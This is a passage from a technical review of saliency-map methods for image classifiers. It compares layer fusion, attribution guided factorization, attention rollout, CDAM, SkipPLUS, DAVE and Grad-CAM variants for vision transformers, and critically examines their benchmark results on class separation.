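Rebuffi and colleagues compared the best single layer with the best combination of layers in the pointing game on all PASCAL VOC images. Selective NormGrad, one of their own methods, multiplies activations by gradients, keeps the positive products and measures their overall size.

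| Method | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, combined | VGG16, best layer | VGG16, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 90.2% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 86.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3% | 90.5% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 90.7% | 88.6% | 82.1% | 78.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3% | 81.0% | 75.8% | 74.4% |

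On each network, combining layers improved three of the nine methods tested and made the other six worse. Grad-CAM lost six points on VGG16, as one would expect, because it gives every location in an early layer the same channel weights.

For gradient times activation, the gain was larger on the difficult images, from 81.9% to 83.8% on the ResNet-50 and from 74.5% to 77.4% on the VGG16. Luck may account for part of the improvement, since these are the best of eight combinations, but probably not all of it, because the product weighted by classification accuracy raised the score in all four cases. The product weighted by variation in activations was slightly better on the ResNet-50 but lowered the VGG16 score by 2.9 points, probably because it gave too little weight to the last two layers.

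These higher pointing-game scores show that early layers can help place the peak on the object, but they don't show that the added detail is specific to the class. When the maps are multiplied, a late map can select the cat while an early map adds edges that would look much the same for any class, as in Guided Grad-CAM.

Rebuffi and colleagues also measured something close to what FullGrad loses by taking absolute values. Ordinary NormGrad, which ignores signs, scored 72.2% on the difficult images with the ResNet-50, against 77.0% for the selective version. With the VGG16, the scores were 64.8% and 72.6%. The two versions differ in a few other details, but one would expect such a drop if the signs carry class information.

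### Meta-saliency

Rebuffi and colleagues' other way of strengthening the class signal is the small training step described earlier, which they call meta-saliency. It works with any of the methods above. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the loss for the chosen class, a number that falls as the network with weights $\theta$ becomes more confident in that class. Instead of the gradient of this loss, they use the gradient of the loss after one small training step of size $\epsilon$. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives,

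$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(\theta-\epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta)\big)\approx\nabla\ell(\theta)-2\epsilon H\,\nabla\ell(\theta)\approx\nabla\ell\big(\theta-2\epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta)\big).$$

The last expression doesn't require computing $H$, which would be impractical for a large network. It is the ordinary gradient of a network that has taken one training step of size $2\epsilon$, so the method needs only one extra forward and backward pass.

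The step weakened the correlation between maps for different classes. It also made maps survive longer when Rebuffi and colleagues randomised the weights from the output down, which they attribute to the step being toward the target class. If the step partly retrains the layers that the test has just randomised, the surviving map describes a different network from the one being tested. The same objection applies to ordinary use, since a user usually wants to know why the original network made its prediction.

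### Fusing class activation maps

Several later methods combine class activation maps from different layers, but simply adding Grad-CAM maps together can make them less accurate. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* used maps from a VGG16 to outline objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. Maps from the last of the network's five stages had an average overlap of 25.3% with the correct outlines, but adding the maps from all five stages lowered this to 21.6%. Discarding negative gradients and the smallest fifth of the positive ones raised the combined score to 28.3%. FullGrad scored 28.2%, and LayerCAM, which weights each location separately, rose from 26.1% to 30.8% when it used all five stages.

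*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fusion works because it weights each location separately. It arranges a layer's gradients in a table with one row per location and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average, while HiResCAM uses the whole table. SVD-Fusion CAM uses a singular value decomposition to keep only the one to three strongest patterns in the table, then multiplies the result by the activations location by location.

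They compared this with SVD-Grad-CAM, a related method that reduces each channel to a single weight. Both methods used the same networks, layers and fusion rule. The table shows pointing-game scores for brain scans with tumours and for PASCAL VOC photographs.

| Weights | Layers | Brain scans | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | last only | 20.5% | 90.0% |
| One per channel | two combined | 18.7% | 90.5% |
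| One per location and channel | last only | 25.8% | 91.2% |
| One per location and channel | two combined | 43.3% | 94.7% |

Fusion helped most with small targets. An object filling a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about $\rho HW$ cells of an $H\times W$ grid. Pituitary tumours fill 1.41% of a scan on average, which is 0.9 cells on the last layer's 8×8 grid and 12.7 cells on the earlier layer's 30×30 grid. Adding the earlier layer raised the score for these tumours from 7.3% to 27.7%. In photographs, the gain was 21 points for objects filling less than 5% of the image and 1 point for those filling more than 35%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend fusion when the target occupies fewer than about four cells of the last layer's grid.

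This rule is useful because one can apply it before computing any maps. Winsor-CAM, another 2026 method, instead combines Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers and limits the influence of extreme values. However, fusion gave a worse result when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues deleted the most salient pixels of the brain scans first. The average class score was 0.51 with the fused map and 0.45 with the single-layer map, where lower is better. They argue that this result is less reliable because deleting scattered pixels from a scan produces an unrealistic image.

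Their only evidence about class dependence comes from randomising the final classifier on 60 scans and correlating the maps before and after. The correlation was 0.28 for the fused map, 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.92 for LayerCAM. LayerCAM's map therefore barely depended on the classifier, perhaps because the method drops negative gradients, so its good segmentation scores are weaker evidence of class separation. Each scan also contains only one type of tumour, so a method could find the tumour without distinguishing between types.

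*CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) gets finer maps without using early layers. It enlarges the photograph in steps from 224 to about 1,000 pixels across, which also enlarges the last layer's grid. It skips any copy that changes the prediction, averages the activations and the gradients separately over the remaining copies, then multiplies the two averages. On a ResNet-50, it scored 94.2% on the pointing game, against 90.4% for Grad-CAM, and 88.8% against 82.3% on the difficult images. The gains on a VGG16 were small or absent.

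CAMERAS therefore beat Rebuffi and colleagues' best combination of layers on the ResNet-50, though not on the VGG16, but it requires running the network several times. Its coverage is also the same as Grad-CAM's. The finer grid locates the evidence in the last layer more precisely, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers contributed to that evidence.

### Attribution guided factorization

Gur and colleagues designed attribution guided factorization to counter the saliency bias, in which strong activations dominate the map for every class. The method covers every layer and is meant to renew the class signal on the way back from the output to the input. It carries two streams from layer to layer, the ordinary gradient and relevance, and corrects the relevance at each convolutional layer using that layer's activations and gradients.

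The starting signal already favours the chosen class. The method gives every class $k$ an artificial score based on how close its logit $S_k$ is to the target's logit $S_t$:

$$S_t\exp\!\left(-\frac12\left(\frac{S_k-S_t}{\max_j|S_j-S_t|}\right)^{2}\right).$$

It then turns these scores into probabilities. If the logits are 6 for a cat, 10 for a dog and 0 for a truck, the network's own probability for the cat is about 0.02. With the artificial scores it is 0.72, so the dog no longer dominates. However, the formula only works for positive logits. If the target's logit is negative, the target receives the lowest artificial score.

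At each convolutional layer, the method passes relevance down by two rules. The first divides relevance in proportion to the size of each activation times the size of its weight, and gives a map $P$. The second uses only the sizes of the weights, and gives a map $Q$ that is blurrier and less sensitive to edges. Neither rule can subtract evidence, so on their own they would probably lose the class signal, as Sixt and colleagues proved for long products of non-negative matrices.

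### Separating foreground from background

The factorization uses the sign of $P$ to divide the layer's cells into a provisional foreground and background. It converts the activations to values between 0 and 1, averages them over each group to get two typical profiles, and then represents every cell as a mixture of the two.

Suppose a layer has two channels, with profiles $(0.9,0.5)$ for the foreground and $(0.5,0.9)$ for the background. A cell with values $(0.86,0.54)$ is 0.9 parts foreground and 0.1 parts background, so it scores $0.9-0.1=0.8$. A cell with values $(0.58,0.82)$ is 0.2 parts foreground and 0.8 parts background, so it scores $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, which the method sets to zero. A cell that $P$ put in the wrong group can still get the right score if its features resemble the other group's. This probably helps the map cover the whole animal instead of a few decisive patches.

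The method does this once for the activations and once for the gradients, giving the maps $F_x$ and $F_\nabla$. It also computes $M$, the positive part of the activations times the gradients, averaged over the channels. It combines them into a correction:

$$r=Q+F_\nabla+\frac{F_x+M}{1+e^{-P}}.$$

Strong activations can bias $F_x$ and $M$ toward the wrong object, so the denominator reduces both where the relevance is low. A cell with $P=1$ keeps 73% of their sum, and a cell with $P=-1$ keeps 27%.

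Finally, the method adds $r$ to $P$ and subtracts the average of $r$ from every cell with nonzero relevance. If $P=(0.4,0.3,0.2,0.1)$ and $r=(1,0.6,0.2,0.2)$, the average of $r$ is 0.5 and the new relevance is $(0.9,0.4,-0.1,-0.2)$. The total is still 1, but the two cells with the least support are now negative.

This step could explain how the method avoids convergence. The theorem describes a chain of multiplications, whereas this method adds new information at every convolutional layer, some of it from the gradient for the chosen class. But the gradient's class signal becomes weaker and noisier toward the input, so the corrections in early layers may add more texture than class information. Gur and colleagues' pictures of the separate terms support this. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, with "cat" as the target, $F_x$ highlighted parts of the dog at the earlier layers shown.

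### What the perturbation scores show

The table compares more methods on Gur and colleagues' negative perturbation test, in which higher scores are better. They ran it on ImageNet with a VGG-19. RAP is an earlier relevance method that two of them also worked on.

| Method | Predicted class | True class | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 10.4 | 10.5 | +0.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 12.0 | 12.1 | +0.1 |
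| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 26.8 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| CLRP | 29.8 | 31.6 | +1.8 |
| SGLRP | 29.9 | 32.4 | +2.5 |
| FullGrad | 32.1 | 32.4 | +0.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 | +1.6 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 | 0.0 |
| Attribution guided factorization | 38.9 | 40.0 | +1.1 |

Their method has the highest score in both tests. It leads RAP by 0.2 for the predicted class and 1.3 for the true class, and it leads Grad-CAM by 1.1 and 0.6. The changes in score from the predicted-class test to the true-class test are harder to interpret. Gur and colleagues write that class-agnostic methods "either perform worse or experience insignificant change" on the true-class test, and treat this as a sign that FullGrad and RAP ignore the class.

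A class-agnostic method must score the same in both tests because it produces the same maps, but equal scores don't prove that a method is class-agnostic. A method that drew a new random map for every class would also score the same on average, even though its maps for different classes would be unrelated. Integrated Gradients may partly resemble this random method. Its score hardly changed, yet in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* its maps for the most and least likely classes had a correlation of only about 0.5. When noisy masks ruin the image whichever class they explain, the test is unlikely to detect a difference between the maps.

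Even a perfect method might show little change, because only misclassified images count, and a VGG-19 misclassifies roughly 28% of ImageNet. An average change of 1.1 points is therefore about 4 points on those images. Many of the network's mistakes also involve similar classes. If it mistakes a malamute for a husky, correct maps for both breeds may mark the same dog, and masking everything else won't correct the prediction.

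The size of the change is not a good measure of class separation either. By that measure, Gur and colleagues' own method would be less class-specific than Grad-CAM and both contrastive methods. When they applied Grad-CAM eight layers earlier in the network, it scored only 16.0 and 16.5, a change of 0.5, which is larger than FullGrad's. They report no margins of error, so it is difficult to tell whether a change of 0.3 differs from zero.

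The maps for photographs with two objects are better evidence. RAP, FullGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation gave similar maps for both classes, while attribution guided factorization clearly separated the classes and showed more detail than Grad-CAM. Correlating the maps over a few thousand such photographs would have been more convincing than a selection of examples.

### Segmentation and ablation

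The next table gives further results from Gur and colleagues' comparison of maps with outlines of the objects.

| Method | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, mAP | PASCAL VOC, accuracy | PASCAL VOC, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.5% | 62.4% | 52.6% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM, four layers earlier | 65.5% | 61.6% | 18.4% | 44.5% |
| FullGrad | 75.8% | 70.6% | 26.9% | 19.7% |
| RAP | 78.8% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 39.6% |
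| Attribution guided factorization | 79.9% | 76.7% | 77.5% | 45.9% |

Their method scored best on both datasets, well above the contrastive methods. Its lead over RAP was larger on PASCAL VOC, where photographs often contain several classes. This is consistent with better class separation.

However, the accuracy figures depend heavily on how a map is turned into an outline. Gur and colleagues used the average value as the threshold for Grad-CAM and FullGrad, as they did for ordinary relevance maps, but used zero for their own method. Moving Grad-CAM four layers earlier cut its PASCAL VOC accuracy by about two thirds but raised its mAP to within 1.4 points of their method's. FullGrad did much worse than Grad-CAM in their tests but better in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, which chose its thresholds differently and used another network.

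Gur and colleagues removed parts of the method and repeated the predicted-class perturbation test for each version. This ablation raises more doubt about how the method works.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 38.9 |
| Without any correction ($P$ only) | 38.2 |
| Without $F_x$ | 37.5 |
| Without the reduction where relevance is low | 37.5 |
| Without $M$ | 37.2 |
| Without $F_\nabla$ | 37.1 |
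| Grad-CAM as the correction | 37.1 |
| Without $Q$ | 34.6 |

Removing all the corrections lowered the score by only 0.7 points, less than removing any one of them. The factorization therefore adds little to the score by itself, and its parts seem to work only together. The most important single part was $Q$, which uses neither the activations nor the gradients.

All these scores are for the predicted class, so the table doesn't show which part of the method separates classes. The corrections could matter much more for class separation than for the overall score, since $P$ alone should converge. One test would be to repeat the ablation on photographs of two animals and compare the two maps from each version. This would show whether the gradient terms restore the class signal or whether most of it comes from the modified starting probabilities.

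## Vision transformers: attention rollout and its class-specific successors

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a common model, uses patches of 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 image becomes a 14×14 grid of 196 tokens. The network adds a classification token, which doesn't belong to any patch. All the tokens go through 12 blocks, and the classifier then computes the logits from the classification token alone.

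Inside a block, tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token, all of them short lists of numbers. A token gives the most weight to tokens whose keys match its query, and receives a weighted average of their values. If the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the attention weights $A$ and the result $O$ are

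$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad O=AV,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The softmax makes every weight positive and every row of $A$ add up to 1. Each block contains several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned weights. A skip connection then adds the result to the original token.

A standard vision transformer keeps the same grid of patches from the first block to the last, so a map from the last block of ViT-B/16 has 196 cells, four times as many as Grad-CAM gets from a ResNet-50. Taking the map from the last block still leaves out the earlier layers, but it doesn't reduce spatial detail as it would in a convolutional network.

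### Attention rollout

The simplest map for a transformer shows how much weight the classification token gives to each patch in the last block. Researchers call this raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020, originally for language models, to trace attention through every block. Let $\bar A_b$ be the attention weights of block $b$, averaged over its heads, with block 1 nearest the input. Rollout adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the results:

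$$\text{rollout}=(I+\bar A_L)(I+\bar A_{L-1})\cdots(I+\bar A_1).$$

The map is the classification token's row of this matrix, with the token's entry for itself removed and the remaining entries arranged as a grid. For two blocks, the product is $I+\bar A_1+\bar A_2+\bar A_2\bar A_1$. The last term represents indirect routes. If the classification token's weight on a dog patch is 0.5 in block 2, and the dog patch's weight on a cat patch is 0.2 in block 1, this route adds 0.1 to the cat patch's score.

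The rollout formula contains no logits, gradients or class weights. Every $\bar A_b$ depends only on the image, so the map is the same for "cat" and "dog". Rollout covers every attention layer but leaves out the classifier, the only part of the network with separate weights for each class.

Attention rollout also ignores the values $V$. The attention weights show how much information a token receives from a patch, but not whether that information raises or lowers a logit. Chefer and colleagues point out that rollout can therefore give a high score to contributions that should have cancelled out.

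### Adding the class to rollout

Chefer and colleagues keep rollout's chain of matrices but replace the attention weights with scores that depend on the class. They first pass relevance back through the network, starting with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. In ordinary layers they use a version of the positive rule from layer-wise relevance propagation. Transformers usually replace the ReLU with GELU, a smoother function whose output can be negative. A negative activation multiplied by a negative weight raises the next unit, so their rule counts the product as a positive contribution.

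Skip connections need special treatment because they can make relevance scores extremely large. Suppose a skip connection adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1. If the result has a relevance of 1, dividing it in proportion gives the two inputs scores of 1,000 and −999. Matrix multiplication causes a different problem by doubling the total relevance. When a network multiplies 2 by 3, for example, each factor gets all of the relevance.

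Chefer and colleagues fix both problems by rescaling. If the two inputs have total relevances $r_u$ and $r_v$, the method gives them the shares

$$\frac{|r_u|}{|r_u|+|r_v|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|r_v|}{|r_u|+|r_v|}$$

of the relevance that arrived from above. In the skip connection example, each input gets about half. This keeps the totals stable, but both shares are positive even though the second input lowered the sum. The rescaling can therefore turn evidence against a class into evidence for it.

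The next step is where the method differs most from ordinary relevance propagation. At each block, it multiplies the relevance $R_b$ of every attention weight by the gradient $\nabla A_b$ of the chosen class's score with respect to that weight. A positive gradient means that more attention to the patch would raise the score. The method sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix:

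$$\tilde A_b=I+\text{mean over heads of}\,\max(0,\;\nabla A_b\odot R_b).$$

Suppose a block has two heads. For the classification token, the relevances of the cat patch and the dog patch are $(0.3, 0.1)$ in the first head and $(0.1, 0.5)$ in the second, for either class. The gradients in both heads are $(2,-1)$ for the class "cat" and $(-1,2)$ for "dog". For "cat", multiplying the relevances by the gradients gives $(0.6,-0.1)$ and $(0.2,-0.5)$. Setting the negative values to zero and averaging over the heads gives $(0.4,0)$. For "dog", the same steps give $(0,0.6)$. With the relevances alone, the dog patch would score higher for both classes.

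Finally, the method multiplies the matrices $\tilde A_b$ across all blocks, takes the classification token's row, arranges its patch entries in a grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

Every matrix in this product is non-negative, as in the convergence theorem that Sixt and colleagues proved for the positive rule. In that theorem, the matrices are the same for every class, and the class affects only the start of the chain. Here the gradients change each block's matrix, so the cat and dog maps come from different chains. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the two maps to be the same, though it doesn't guarantee that they will differ.

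### How well it works

Chefer and colleagues ran perturbation tests on ViT-Base with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and compared the saliency maps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 images. In the table, higher scores are better for negative perturbation and outline matching (mAP), and lower scores are better for positive perturbation. Partial LRP passes relevance back only as far as the last attention layer.

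| Method | Negative, predicted class | Negative, true class | Positive, predicted class | Positive, true class | Outlines, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.55 | same map | 23.99 | same map | 80.24 |
| Attention rollout | 53.10 | same map | 20.05 | same map | 84.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 42.02 | 34.06 | 33.56 | 71.60 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 43.49 | 43.49 | 41.94 | 41.93 | 55.68 |
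| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 50.49 | 19.64 | 19.64 | 84.67 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 54.16 | 55.04 | 17.03 | 16.04 | 86.03 |

Their method scored best on every measure. They call its margin in the perturbation tests large, which is fair for most of the other methods but less so for rollout. For the predicted class, it beat rollout by only 1.1 points in the negative test and 3 in the positive one. A map that ignores the class can evidently do well on ImageNet, where most photographs have one main object.

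Mapping the true class instead of the predicted class improved the new method's scores by about 0.9 and 1.0 points and Grad-CAM's by 0.5, while the scores of the two relevance methods hardly changed. In photographs of two objects, only Grad-CAM and the new method gave clearly different maps for the two objects, and Chefer and colleagues found Grad-CAM's unconvincing. They also applied their method to BERT, a language model, where it was better than the alternatives at finding the passages of film reviews that people had marked as reasons for a verdict.

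The block nearest the output provides most of the benefit of covering all the blocks. Using only that block lowered the negative perturbation score from 54.16 to 52.43, whereas using only a block near the input lowered it to 37.42. Chefer and colleagues likewise attribute most of their method's advantage to combining relevance with gradients. Replacing the gradients with the attention weights lowered the score by 1.3 points, but this test used only the predicted class, so it doesn't show how much the gradients help separate classes.

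### CDAM: stopping at the last attention layer

If most of the useful signal is in the last block, a simpler method might use only that block. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, do this with a method called CDAM. It takes the tokens that enter the last attention layer and multiplies each number by its gradient. If $T_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in token $i$, the token's score for class $c$ is

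$$\sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial T_{ij}} .$$

HiResCAM applies the same rule as CDAM to the cells of a convolutional layer, but it removes negative scores at the end, whereas CDAM keeps them as evidence against the class.

The score is closely related to attention. The classifier receives only the classification token, so a patch token in the last block can affect the logit only through the attention that the classification token gives it. With one head, and leaving out the patch's effect on the attention weights themselves, the score is

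$$a_i\,(v_i\cdot q_c),$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight, $v_i$ is the patch's value and $q_c$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention layer's output. Suppose the cat patch has a weight of 0.3 and the dog patch 0.5. Raw attention marks the dog more strongly. If $v_i\cdot q_c$ for the class "cat" is 2 at the cat patch and −1 at the dog patch, CDAM gives them 0.6 and −0.5. A patch with no attention gets a score of zero for every class.

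Brocki and colleagues tested class separation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each contain objects of at least two classes. They blurred pixels from most to least salient and then in the reverse order, plotted one object's logit each time, and measured the area between the two curves. They repeated the test with the map for the other object. A class-agnostic method should score the same both times, and a good class-specific one should do much worse with the wrong map. The table includes two variants of CDAM that average over noisy or interpolated tokens, as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients do with images. The figures for the wrong map can be calculated from the other two columns.

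| Method | Map for the right object | Map for the other object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 4 | 823 |
| CDAM | 632 | −107 | 739 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | −39 | 708 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | −38 | 681 |
| Integrated Gradients | 574 | 34 | 540 |
| Gradient times input | 439 | 6 | 433 |
| Relevance propagation | 643 | 350 | 293 |
| Partial LRP | 348 | 345 | 3 |
| Raw attention | 393 | 393 | 0 |
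| SmoothGrad | −4 | 7 | −11 |

This is better evidence than the comparison of predicted and true classes, because both classes are present in every image. The methods that use gradients near the output separate the classes best. Grad-CAM came close to Integrated CDAM, although Brocki and colleagues omit it from their list of runners-up.

The method that Brocki and colleagues label relevance propagation is a simpler successor to the original method from Chefer and colleagues' group. It multiplies attention by its gradient and accumulates the result over every layer. Using the wrong object's map lowered its score by less than half. It covers far more of the network than CDAM does, but much of its map is the same for both classes. Brocki and colleagues did not test the original method, so this result may not apply to it.

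Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also trace the class score back to the pixels, but their maps for the wrong object barely helped predict the right object's logit. Their maps therefore depend on the class, at least in this transformer, which contradicts the view that such methods are class-agnostic in practice. SmoothGrad's result is harder to interpret because its maps were no better than chance even for the right object.

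The choice of network may favour methods that work back from the output through only the last layers. Brocki and colleagues froze a transformer that had been trained without labels, using a method called DINO, and trained only a linear classifier on top. The frozen layers never learned the ImageNet classes, so one would expect the class signal to be strongest near the classifier. CDAM also does not show how the earlier blocks produced the tokens, and Brocki and colleagues acknowledge that it explains only the last block and the classifier.

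That may be enough in some applications. In a transformer trained to classify lung nodules as benign or malignant, raw attention almost always marked the nodule, whatever the diagnosis. CDAM also showed which parts pushed the score towards malignancy and which pushed it away.

### Leaving out the early layers

CDAM explains one block to make its maps class-specific. Other researchers leave out early blocks to reduce noise. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz et al., 2024) examined DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution forward through the network to the logit. DecompX's maps were noisy when it started from the first layers. Starting later helped a lot, but the best layer was hard to choose in advance.

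Their solution is to try many starting points and add up the maps. Let $f_l$ be the part of the network from layer $l$ onward, $x_l$ its input, and $\mathcal A$ any attribution method. For a network with layers 0 to $L-1$,

$$\text{SkipPLUS}=\sum_{l=\lceil L/2\rceil}^{L-1}\mathcal A(f_l)(x_l).$$

In a 12-layer network, this adds six maps together. All six explain the last layer, but only one explains the seventh, so the sum gives more weight to layers near the output. The first six layers count as preprocessing under Rao and colleagues' definition of coverage.

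Addition also avoids a problem with rollout, where multiplying many small numbers can leave values close to zero. ALTI, a rollout-based method, gave nearly blank maps on a ViT-Base and did worse than random maps. It worked reasonably well on EVA Large, a bigger transformer, so testing it on only one model would have been misleading.

Mehri and colleagues tested two ImageNet models and one trained on bone X-rays. DecompX with SkipPLUS was the best method on nearly every measure, including how well the maps matched the outlines of objects. Other methods rivaled it only in tests on EVA Large that add the most salient patches first. Even random maps do well on those tests, because transformers are robust to randomly missing patches.

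The evidence on class separation is much more limited. Mehri and colleagues compared maps for "zebra" and "elephant" on a few photographs containing both animals, which they described as a preliminary evaluation. SkipPLUS also can't add class information to a method that has none. Applied to raw attention, it gives a cleaner map that is still the same for every class.

*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (Im, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in work on image compression, where a small transformer on a phone or sensor decides which patches to send to a larger one on a server. The small network's attention was noisy in the early layers, concentrated on the main object in the middle ones, and drifted to parts of the background in the last few. Raw attention shows this drift, while rollout accumulates the early noise.

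They therefore apply rollout to only some of the layers:

$$(I+\bar A_{12})(I+\bar A_{11})\cdots(I+\bar A_7).$$

The shortened rollout includes the last layers, despite the drift, because they directly shape the classification token. To choose the range of layers, Im and colleagues had the small network select 60, 80 or 100 of the 196 patches and measured how accurately the large network classified the image from those patches alone. Starting at layer 7 worked best for two of the three small networks they tried, and layer 5 worked best for the third. The shortened rollout beat both raw attention and full rollout. In the range that mattered for their system, it also roughly matched the gradient-weighted method from Chefer's group, without a backward pass.

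This result shows that most of rollout's weakness on such tasks comes from the layers it includes. It doesn't show that the class is unimportant, since Im and colleagues always wanted the patches for the image's main class. Their formula still gives one map per image. The test also depends on what the large network needs, so the selected patches might not be the ones the small network used.

The drift may not occur in every transformer. Im and colleagues show it in DeiT-Tiny, which was trained with labels, and illustrate it with a few photographs. Brocki and colleagues chose DINO partly because its last-layer attention outlines objects clearly. The best layer for a map could therefore depend on how the network was trained as well as its architecture.

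### DAVE: taking the input gradient apart

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, go back to the pixels and try to clean up the input gradient. They write each layer of a transformer as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input, plus a constant. In attention, for example, the input determines the weights $A$, which the layer then uses to average the values. The derivative of such a layer has two parts:

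$$F(X)=L(X)\,X+B,\qquad dF=L(X)\,dX+\big(dL(X)\big)X .$$

DAVE keeps the part that describes what the layer does to its input. It drops the part that describes how the layer's weights would change if the input changed slightly, because that part can be large and unstable even when the layer's behaviour is nearly constant.

The problem appears in the one-variable function $F(x)=L(x)\,x$, where $L(x)=1+0.01\sin(1000x)$. Its ordinary gradient is $L(x)+x\,L'(x)$. The first term stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but the second is $10x\cos(1000x)$, which swings between about −10 and 10 when $x$ is near 1. The small oscillation in $L$ therefore accounts for most of the gradient.

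In a convolutional network with ReLUs and max-pooling, the second part is zero as long as no ReLU turns on or off and no max-pooling unit selects a different input, so dropping it changes nothing. Dropping it therefore matters only in networks whose weights vary smoothly with the input.

The remaining map contains a grid pattern caused by the patches. To remove it, DAVE rotates the image by up to 20 degrees in either direction, adds a little noise, computes the map and rotates the map back. It averages 50 such maps, which blurs the patch grid much more than a feature such as an animal's ear, because only the ear stays in the same place across the maps. DAVE then multiplies the average by the image.

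Wróbel and colleagues tested the maps on four transformers with a grid version of the pointing game, in which higher scores are better.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 55.0% | 55.5% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
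| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 37.5% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

DAVE roughly doubled the ordinary gradient's score on three of the four networks and still produced pixel-level maps. AttnLRP, which adapts relevance propagation to attention, did almost as well on one network but much worse on another. A second test measured the share of salience inside the object's bounding box. DAVE's lead on this test was small, and on ViT-B Chefer and colleagues' method beat it by 80.8% to 78.6%.

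These results suggest that a transformer's input gradient contains a useful signal under a lot of noise. But DAVE recovers that signal partly by dropping some of the gradient, including each pixel's effect on the attention weights, which determine the patches the network takes information from. If a cat's ear matters mainly because it draws attention to the face, the map may understate the ear's importance. Wróbel and colleagues argue that averaging over altered images restores the stable part of the pixels' effect on attention.

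### Many procedures called Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM remains a common choice for transformers, but its original formula doesn't specify how to apply it to them. The formula takes a grid of feature maps, whereas a transformer block contains attention weights and several sets of tokens that could all serve as the grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang et al., 2026) lists six possible places to apply it in each block. Users must also decide whether to average the gradients over the patches or take them from the classification token. For the 12 blocks of ViT-B/16, these choices alone give $6\times12\times2=144$ different maps.

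Wall and colleagues drew such maps for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last one. Some maps from the last layer were nearly blank because the classifier does not use the patch tokens that leave the last block, so their gradients, and any average of them, are zero. CDAM avoids this by using the tokens that enter the last attention layer.

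Wall and colleagues then read 175 papers, published from 2021 onward, that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited none. Only 26 justified their procedure or explicitly relied on a paper that did, and these 26 used 13 distinct procedures. Readers of the other papers often can't tell how the map was made. An author could try many versions and publish the most convincing one.

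This also weakens comparisons between methods. Chefer and colleagues used what they called "the best way we found to apply GradCAM", which treated the classification token's row in the last attention layer as the feature map. Wall and colleagues note that beating this version doesn't show that a method is better than Grad-CAM in general.

In Brocki and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM beat Integrated Gradients at finding the pixels that mattered for the right class. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026), which trains a separate network to produce saliency maps, reports the reverse on ViT-B/16. On a score that combines inserting and deleting pixels, Integrated Gradients got 0.37 and Grad-CAM got 0.21, the worst of all the methods tested. The two studies used different networks and tests, and may also have used different versions of Grad-CAM.

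### What carries over from convolutional networks

The positive rule also fails in vision transformers. In Brocki and colleagues' test, partial LRP scored nearly the same with the right map (348) as with the wrong one (345). Chefer and colleagues' version of partial LRP uses the last attention layer, where CDAM separates classes well. Stopping near the output is therefore not enough to produce a class-specific map, because the rule for the backward pass also matters.

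The explanations for noisy gradients apply less well to vision transformers. A standard vision transformer has no max-pooling layers, and its GELU activation lacks the ReLU's sharp corner. Smoothing also had less effect on transformers in Mehrpanah and colleagues' tests. Yet the plain gradient did badly in Wróbel and colleagues' tests, so transformers seem to have their own sources of noise, including the patch grid and rapidly changing attention weights.

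It is also harder to tell where the evidence came from in a transformer. A token in the last block has already received information from the whole image, so a patch that is bright on the map may contain little evidence of its own. Karjauv's experiment with hidden objects suggests that this matters in practice, since hiding the object affected the background cells of a Swin transformer much more than those of a ResNet-50. A map from the last block can have a fine grid and depend strongly on the class but still mark patches whose evidence came from elsewhere in the image.

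## Comparing methods at the same layer: the grid experiments

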